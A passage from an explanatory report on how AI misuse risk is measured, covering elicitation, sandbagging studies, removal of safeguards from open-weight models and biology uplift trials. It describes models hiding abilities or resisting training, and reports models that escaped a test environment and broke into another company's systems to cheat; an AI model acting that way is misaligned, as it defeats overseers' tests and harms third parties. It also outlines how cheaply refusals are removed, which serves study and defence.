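Models gained little on the two software tests partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is the real exception, since all six models stopped improving within its small usual budget. According to AISI, this is because extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. Weapons biology may resemble medicine in this respect, but a test of medical conversations is not enough evidence to assume so. McFadyen and colleagues also caution that a flat result may come from how they spent the extra tokens, and that another method might have produced larger gains.

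### Leaving out further training

Testers can also miss what a model would do after fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. In one case, models wrote their own programming puzzles, kept the solutions that ran correctly and trained on those. This took about 0.04 per cent of the original computing and improved the smallest model more than switching to one trained with 22 times as much computing. In another case, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers beat a 540-billion-parameter model from the same family on two hard sets of maths problems.

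Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models. A developer that serves a model online can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, so a test without fine-tuning gives a closer estimate of what they could achieve.

The EU's code of practice asks developers to match, in their tests, the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage. AISI's researchers likewise consider how skilled different attackers are at elicitation, whether they know enough about the subject to judge the model's answers, and how much computing power they can afford. Company policies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked one developer down for listing prompting, fine-tuning and tools among its methods without connecting them to what any particular threat actor could do.

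### Tests that run out of difficult tasks

A model that completes nearly every task in a test may be able to do much harder ones, and its score doesn't measure how much harder. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks almost every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks would take a person up to 12 hours. AISI could tell that the models were able to complete long tasks, but it could put only a very loose upper limit on how long.

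METR has also had difficulty measuring the capabilities of recent models. In December 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent and those for older ones by less. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR has since written harder tasks, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

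High reliability is particularly hard to measure. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty, to find the length of task that a model completes 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can keep trying seldom needs such reliability, but one whose first mistake would set off an alarm might need it. A test can therefore be adequate for assessing one threat but not another.

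### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging makes tests understate a model's ability even when the tester has done everything else well. It is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows their true ability. Researchers therefore hide a known ability in a model, then test whether various methods can recover it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), by Greenblatt and colleagues, trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers measured the models' full ability with the password and tested how much of it different methods could recover without it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens the successful ones, recovered most of it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods on similar models and found that fine-tuning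 generally worked better than prompting.

Those experiments tested whether an ability known to be there could be recovered. Real testers don't know whether anything is hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reproduced that situation with a contest between two teams. A red team at AISI prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed unless given a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find which models sandbagged. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are statistical detectors of signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

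The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two models correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging all five.

Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This was a poor way to detect sandbagging, because it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. But someone estimating misuse risk mainly needs the higher score, whether the model was hiding the ability or merely lacked practice.

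That remedy has limits. Training on correct answers from other tests did not work, and neither did training the models to stop refusing. The demonstrations came from a more capable model, but a developer testing its best model has no better model to copy and would have to pay experts to write them. Both sandbagging models were built from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that an ability locked with a password may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals in pursuit of its own goals. A model may also resist training meant to reveal its abilities. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models built to resist such training could do so.

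### How large a margin to add

Since every test may miss something, a developer could act before a model's measured score reaches the danger level. Davidson and colleagues called this a "safety buffer". Supporters can point to abilities that researchers found only after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions one such case, a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users disguised the request. The document concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Supporters therefore argue that a score just below the danger level is no reason to relax, particularly for a model whose weights the developer cannot recall.

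The right size for the safety margin is hard to choose. Suppose a test has a danger level of 50 points, a model scores 35, and each tenfold increase in training compute is worth 10 points. A margin for techniques with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 adds 7 points, and a margin for a gain of 20 adds 13, so the model stays below the danger level with either. A margin for a gain of 1,000 adds 30 points, which puts the model above it. The published estimates don't help in choosing between these margins. Davidson and colleagues calculated that the same fine-tuning was worth a gain of about 5 on one maths test and about 1,700 on a harder one, and they thought some of their own figures were implausibly high.

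The exact margin allowed for capability that tests miss matters less when models' scores are far apart. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, a margin of 12 per cent would have put Claude Opus 4 over the company's threshold, while Sonnet 4 would have needed a margin of about two-thirds. Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Opus 4 alone. It stated no margin, but almost any figure between those two would have led to the same decision.

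Opponents object that a margin with no measured basis can make any test result look alarming. If the developer adds a large enough fixed number of points, even a model that scores zero will fail. People who suspect a hidden ability can also treat every failure to find it as a sign that the model hides it well, and then no test could change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) says that gaps in testing create uncertainty but "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists".

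Developers have to decide how much margin to leave for capability their tests may have missed. The case for a wide margin is strongest where a mistake would be both catastrophic and permanent, as with an open-weight model that might help someone start an epidemic. For a coding assistant served online, a developer can start with a narrower margin and tighten the safeguards if it proves too small. The margin should also shrink as testing becomes more thorough, since a developer that has already tested with fine-tuning, large budgets and hundreds of tries is likely to have missed less. It should be fixed before anyone sees the score, so that neither a developer that wants to release the model nor a critic who wants to stop it can pick the margin that gives the result they want.

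### Measuring the gap afterwards

Testers could replace much of the guesswork about how much capability they miss with a record of how far past scores fell short. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until a larger one no longer helps the model complete harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast performance at high budgets from runs at lower ones, and it thinks elicitation experiments may help predict what later models will do.

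Forecasts like these are most useful if someone checks them. When a model comes out, its testers could publish its score and a forecast of the highest score anyone will get from the same model within six months, given a stated budget and level of skill. Six months later, another team would repeat the test with the best techniques available by then. If testers did this for 20 models, and the later score was no more than 15 points above the first for 19 of them, a developer would have some evidence for choosing a 15-point margin for the next model. Testers could keep separate records for hacking, chemistry and biology to see whether one margin works for all three, though the HealthBench result makes that doubtful.

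The record would not mean much unless testers committed to a plan in advance. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for pre-registering AI tests, in which researchers record their plans before they see any results. If the plan states the number of tries, the token budget and the passing score, nobody can quietly change them afterwards.

The second team would also need access to the original model, which the developer may have altered or retired. Some elicitation methods are too dangerous to publish, though testers could still report how much time, money and skill they used. Repeating a test would not expose an ability that a model hid from both teams. To estimate how often that happens, organisers could include models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden, as Taylor and colleagues did, and count how many the testers find.

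## How fast a blocked or removed capability can be restored

A test may find a dangerous ability that a safeguard blocks in the released model. The protection this gives depends on how long someone would need to undo the safeguard. Published estimates range from minutes to longer than any test has lasted, mainly because they describe different tasks. An actor may want to stop a model from refusing questions it can already answer, restore knowledge that its developer removed or left out, or teach it a skill it never had. Stopping refusals usually takes little work. Restoring missing knowledge can take far more, and the work needed to teach a new skill depends heavily on how capable the model already was.

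The estimates also use different units. A training run may occupy two computer chips for most of a day with nobody attending to it, so machine hours, working hours and calendar days can differ widely. Calendar time is the right unit to compare with a developer's response time. The money, data and expertise required limit how many people could do the work.

### Ending refusals

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so someone with the weights has little to rebuild. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to about 1 per cent, using a single graphics card and spending less than $200. Larger models are harder to alter, but people have removed the refusals from some big open-weight models within days of release, and have done the same to Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters.

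Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether further training could remove the model's refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that this training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. The model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science, so the training had not made it noticeably less able.

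Most actors would not have to do this work themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Downloading one takes perhaps an hour.

Some models need almost no work to get past their safeguards, even in their original form. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks and found that safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks, but complied after a few repeat attempts.

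UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then examined Kimi K3 in the days before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive operations or trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Restoring that kind of help would therefore take roughly no time. These tests covered only hacking, so the same models may be better guarded on weapons.

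Users of a model served online cannot alter its weights, so they have to get past its refusals and filters. Developers have made this harder. In December 2025 the UK institute reported that the time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a fortyfold increase. An ordinary criminal would probably take longer, but could save time by copying a jailbreak that a specialist had already found, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

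### Recovering knowledge that was removed or left out

Developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge can try to remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning, or keep the relevant text out of the training data. Unlearning has a poor record. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make open-weight models resist tampering and finds that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo them. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. Jain and colleagues (2023) suggested that this happens because fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of what a model knows, which a little more training removes.

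Fine-tuning can restore a blocked capability even when the person doing it isn't trying to. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. When they fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

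To test the alternative, the team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents about dual-use biology, using a list of suspicious terms and, in one version, a separate model to recheck some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training, many of them harmless. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1 per cent, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology.

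The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific text of the kind the filter had removed. Each attempt ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens and took roughly 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted relearning for the full run, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

That is the best published result for any safeguard on an open-weight model, but it sets only a lower limit on the effort an attacker would need. Running two chips for 17 hours costs about $140 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. In its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, more than 7,000 times as much. The 305 million tokens amounted to about 0.06 per cent of the original training text, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would close after 0.1 per cent or 10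 per cent.

An attacker may run out of suitable text before running out of computing power. Each model was trained on the same collection of papers twice, and a third or fourth pass would probably teach it less than the first. An attacker who wanted to go much further would need more text on the subject and enough knowledge to choose it well. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, write that enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can do is make the work sufficiently burdensome.

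The experiment's results are hard to apply to the leading models because the models tested were small, and the team stopped improving them once the unfiltered one reached 50 per cent on a standard set of questions about biological threats. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a fact, and may also use the remaining harmless text to work out some of what the filter removed. The questions were also an imperfect measure because they tested factual knowledge related to weapons instead of the ability to make one. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

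A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, which is a reason to use it alongside filtering. But none of the defences, alone or together, held up when the model was both trained further and given the relevant text.

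Restoring a model's access to a publicly available fact takes as long as finding a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then offers little uplift, since a person who can find the paper can read it. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a novice who has collected forty papers and cannot understand them, because the model may be able to combine and explain them.

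Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out a narrow scientific topic or examples of toxic language does not. They leave open whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material from the training data and used only about half of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, to stop refusing, and then compared them. The reduction made no clear difference to biology scores. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. If 1,000 documents mention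 a fact, removing a random half leaves about 500, which may be enough for a model to learn it.

Wallace and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same comparison. They reason that if having twice as much biology text made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding more to gpt-oss. But they acknowledge that restoring the documents they had filtered out might raise the model's ability further, and they did not try this.

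Teaching a model false information has not worked as a substitute for leaving knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data that included biology documents deliberately rewritten to be false. These models were slightly slower to learn the real material later, but many of them scored higher on the biology questions than models whose training data had only been filtered. The team suspects that even false documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess well.

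### Teaching a skill the model never had

To teach a model a new skill, an actor needs the weights, examples of the skill or a way to score attempts at it, training equipment, and people who can judge the results. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most thorough public attempt to measure what such training could achieve.

Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure sum on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do, using the training methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They gave one version of gpt-oss extra training in biology, with access to a web browser, and trained another to break into computer systems.

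Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the altered model scored above the experts' baseline of 20 per cent. But the altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built a dataset to improve that skill.

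OpenAI cared most about how the altered gpt-oss compared with o3, a model it had already judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two were about equal on average. Existing open-weight models scored close to the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

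Extra training improved the model's hacking even less. The team trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Neither version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and o3 didn't either. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security.

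The model might solve more puzzles if it were allowed repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-funded group searching published source code for flaws could make that many attempts, since nobody would notice the failures. On a live network, however, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the attacker.

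Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from the web browser, neither of which helped with hacking. Training on specialist data, the expensive part of the exercise, therefore added rather little new skill. This result depends on the model and does not necessarily apply to others. Gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use, so it had less left to gain, and a more capable base model might respond differently to the same data.

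The team may also have missed some of what a determined attacker could do, because its tools were basic and its datasets were fairly small, with no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. However, the team did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so its comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

An actor might also get help from a stronger model without breaking its safeguards. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a weaker model on a stronger model's harmless outputs can increase the weaker model's harmful capabilities.

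### Why measured times are unreliable

Researchers have to stop testing at some point, but an attacker may continue. Suppose five testers each spend up to 40 hours trying to defeat a safeguard. Three succeed, after 5, 12 and 30 hours, and two are still trying when time runs out. The three successes took about 16 hours on average, but that figure leaves out the other two testers. Counting them as if they had succeeded at 40 hours raises the average to about 25 hours, which is still too low because both would have needed more than 40.

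If the chance of success in the next hour stays constant, a better estimate divides everyone's total time by the number of successes:

estimated mean = (5 + 12 + 30 + 40 + 40) / 3 ≈ 42 hours

The correct figure is more than two and a half times the one calculated from the successes alone. This method suits a search for a jailbreak, where luck plays a large part, but not fine-tuning, where a model learns gradually and the useful evidence is how its score changes during training. If the score is still flat after 10,000 steps, the safeguard may last much longer, but if it has begun to climb, the attacker may be close to restoring the capability.

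The testers' skill can matter more than the number of hours they spend. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their datasets. Most people might never manage work that takes OpenAI's engineers two weeks, while a state laboratory with more staff might finish it in ten days.

A low refusal rate can also exaggerate what an attacker has regained, because removing refusals sometimes damages the model. For example, a model might attempt 5 per cent of dangerous questions and get 80 per cent of those right, so that a user receives a correct answer 4 per cent of the time. With its safeguards removed, it might attempt every question but get only 50 per cent right. The user would receive far more correct answers, but a tester who reported only that refusals had fallen to zero would miss the drop in accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent. Wallace and colleagues avoided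 this problem by testing knowledge as well as refusals, and every measurement of reactivation time should include both tests.

Estimates of reactivation time also become too long as they age, because people share tools and altered copies of models, hardware gets cheaper, and AI models can increasingly do some of the engineering. An undated estimate is therefore of little use, and one from two years ago is best read as an upper limit on the time someone with the same skills would need now.

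### The quickest route

All of these measurements concern a particular model, but an actor usually wants an ability and does not care which model supplies it. If one model's safeguards would take six months to defeat and another model will help today, the first model's safeguards add no delay. The time that matters for misuse is

effective reactivation time = min(R, A, W)

Here R is the time to restore the ability in the model under assessment, A is the time to get it from another available model, and W is the time to wait for a better open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A route counts only if it leads to a model good enough for the task. If no other model has the ability yet, A is infinite and does not affect the result.

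Switching models is often the cheapest option. In the UK institute's tests, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and around $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far. An actor need not choose the second model, since a reseller has sent requests refused by one model on to others. *Open-weight models*, a research collection from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 study of a later model, GLM-5.3. For roughly $1,000 each, the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. Someone who wanted only such exploits would gain nothing by attacking the safeguards of a more capable model.

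Someone who wants an ability that only the best closed models have can wait for open-weight models to catch up instead of breaking a safeguard. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in hacking ability was six to seven months.

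In the UK institute's tests, the gap was four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute and Epoch AI used different tasks, so the later figure is not evidence that the gap has widened again.

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker spends a million dollars in August 2025 trying to bring gpt-oss up to the level of o3. Without a strong reason to hurry, that attacker would have done better to wait. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss a score of about 141 on its general index and o3 a score of about 147. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released with open weights in January 2026, scored about 148, so the attacker could have downloaded a model of roughly o3's general ability less than six months later. The index does not measure weapons biology, and its scores have wide margins of error.

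The wait gets shorter every day after a closed model's release. If open-weight models take L days to match it, and an actor starts t days after its release, then

W = max(0, L − t) + r

where r is the time needed to end the open-weight model's refusals. Suppose that L is 200 days, close to Epoch AI's figure for hacking, that r is two days, and that no other model has the ability in the meantime. The effective reactivation time, in days, is then:

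| When the actor starts | Safeguard that takes 5 days to defeat | Safeguard that takes 90 days | Safeguard that takes 700 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release | 5 | 90 | 202 |
| 100 days later | 5 | 90 | 102 |
| 190 days later | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 250 days later | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Replacing the 5-day safeguard with the 90-day one delays an actor who starts on release day by 85 days. Replacing the 90-day safeguard with the 700-day one delays the same actor by another 112 days, far less than the 610 days one would expect from a test of the safeguard. For an actor who starts 190 days after release, the 700-day safeguard adds no delay beyond the 90-day one. Waiting also takes no skill and gives the developer nothing to detect, so responding quickly to suspicious accounts does not help against it.

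Even these figures may be too long, because an actor can try several routes at once. Suppose that two independent routes each take 100 days on average, with the same chance of success on every day. For times of this kind, the rates add:

1 / (combined mean) = 1/100 + 1/100

so the first success comes after 50 days on average. An analyst who took the smaller of the two averages would say 100. The correction matters most where routes are similar in length and unpredictable. It matters little where one is much faster than the rest.

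Other considerations make the minimum too short. It applies only to an actor who knows which route is quickest, and an inexperienced one may spend months on the wrong model. A lag measured on an index is also an average over many tasks, and open-weight models may take longer to reproduce a sudden advance. In April 2026, the UK institute saw two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. It warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict when open-weight models would match them.

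Kimi K3 has only partly caught up with the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed their simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. By July 2026, an actor who needed one success against a weakly defended network no longer had to wait for a model that could achieve it, but one who needed to take over an up-to-date browser still did.

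The lag in biology could differ from both of Epoch AI's figures. If the developers of open-weight models removed dangerous biology from their training data as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues did, an open-weight model could match a closed one in general ability and still lack the relevant knowledge. The lag would then last until someone released a capable open-weight model without the filter, so filtering is much more valuable if every leading open-weight developer does it than if only one does.

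A developer could misuse this reasoning to argue that its own safeguards are pointless because an actor would use another model instead. If every developer did so, there would soon be no safeguards anywhere. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same problem when developers judge each open-weight release only by its marginal risk. The developer of the most capable open-weight model has the weakest case for this argument, because its release gives actors capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for.

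A closed model's safeguards are useful even when the lag limits what they can achieve. The UK institute describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model without the same safeguards. If attackers can defeat those safeguards in five days, defenders lose most of that time. A developer can therefore aim for safeguards that last at least as long as the expected lag, and put further effort into responding faster or helping defenders prepare.

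## Whether a model's ability becomes an actor's ability

Someone who defeats a model's safeguards, or finds a model without any, gains a source of advice. Making a biological weapon would also take materials, equipment, laboratory skill, secrecy, patience through months of failure, and perhaps several people who can work together. A model may help with only some of these, so one person can be much closer to causing harm than another who has the same model.

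### Ladders and gates

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide to testing models, describes that distance as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are the actor's resources, such as training, money, staff and equipment. Every actor starts with some rungs, and a model may add some of the missing ones.

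A model can explain a procedure to a novice, but the novice still has no laboratory, supplier or practice. A trained scientist may have all three and lack only knowledge of a neighbouring field. A state already has most of what it needs and might use a model mainly to save time. AI does not supply equipment such as centrifuges, but CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that it could help states build nuclear weapons if they already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants.

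The people a model helps most are not always the ones it makes most dangerous. Suppose an attack requires level ten ability. A model that raises a novice from level two to level six gives more help than one that raises a specialist from level nine to level ten, but only the specialist's gain makes an attack feasible.

Few attempts are certain to succeed or fail, so it helps to put the steps as probabilities:

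P(attack) = P(plan) × P(materials) × P(laboratory work) × P(release)

Each term is conditional on success at the steps before it. Someone who already has a 50 per cent chance of making a sound plan can at most double their overall chance by planning better. If they have only a 2 per cent chance of getting through the laboratory work, help with that step could in principle raise their overall chance fiftyfold. The hardest step leaves the most room for uplift, which is why researchers argue so much about laboratory work.

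A knowledgeable chatbot may also help an actor keep a plan secret by reducing the number of people they need to consult, although buying supplies and renting space still leave traces. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that each failure makes would-be attackers more likely to give up, so a model that explains what went wrong may keep some of them going.

Hacking involves far fewer physical steps. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and, without being told to, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat. An actor with access to a model like that may need to supply little more than a goal.

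### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people and had, by most estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. Seiichi Endo, who ran its biological work, had trained in virology. From 1990 its members tried and failed to make botulinum toxin. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have caught the disease. Scientists later identified the bacteria as a strain used in animal vaccines. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people in 1995.

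Klempner attributes the cult's failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing something and seldom write down. Klempner argues that a scientific paper cannot explain why a reader's culture has failed, but a frontier model may be able to.

How much a model would have helped depends on the failure. The cult used a vaccine strain partly out of ignorance, and a model might well have caught the mistake if the cult had described accurately what it had. The model could not have supplied a more dangerous strain. It might have suggested why the toxin did not work or why the spraying went badly, but members would still have had to make and test each change, with the accidents and complaints that testing brought.

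The cult's strict hierarchy was a separate problem. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, concluded that it made weapons work easy to start and fund but distorted members' judgement of how the work was going. A model could have given them a second opinion, but not always a reliable one. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, reviewers found that it offered optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until a user challenged it. Some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. Users who knew how to question the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. A group that discourages criticism might therefore have become more confident without making progress towards a weapon.

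The cult's chemists also had to do difficult and dangerous practical work, and they managed enough of it to kill people in the sarin attack. A shortage of hands-on skill therefore cannot fully explain the failures in biology.

### Trials on a screen

The early trials found little uplift. RAND's red-team study, published in January 2024, had 36 people plan biological attacks in small teams, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Graders found no significant difference between the two groups' plans, although the models' refusals had hindered the teams using them. That same month, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both trials.

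Later trials found larger effects. According to CSIS, the UK's AISI reported in 2025 that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The difference in success rates is smaller than the odds ratio may suggest. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 per cent of the model group did, or 2.7 times the rate.

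In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, using models for some and only the internet for others. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task each, with or without models. Those with models could choose among several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

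Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, which is again a ratio of odds. On three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, novices with models averaged 25 per cent, while the best model alone scored 49 per cent. Novices may discard good answers because they cannot judge them.

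The advantage disappeared on a virology design task for which all the novices received the key scientific paper. Those with models scored 53 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for those without. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result less reliable, but it suggests that models help partly by finding the right source.

### Trials in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of whether such help carries over to physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models with safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked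 without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
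| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. But only nine people completed all three core tasks, too few to rule out a useful effect. At that success rate, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the work and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

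The models did worst at assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants did not always use the models well either, and four in ten never uploaded a photograph for one to examine. The heaviest users had no clear advantage at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Active Site had also removed most of the other obstacles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and hourly pay, and they didn't need to work in secret. A novice planning an attack would have to find the laboratory and materials secretly and work unpaid, so the trial probably overstates what such a person could do in eight weeks. However, the novice could take longer and use a newer model.

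Smaller laboratory trials have not found clear uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a chosen protein. The pilot compared staff who had a reasoning model with staff who had only the internet, but with about ten participants it could have detected only a very large difference. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic reported no sign of uplift in a small study of its own, in which everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet.

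### Newer models and trained users

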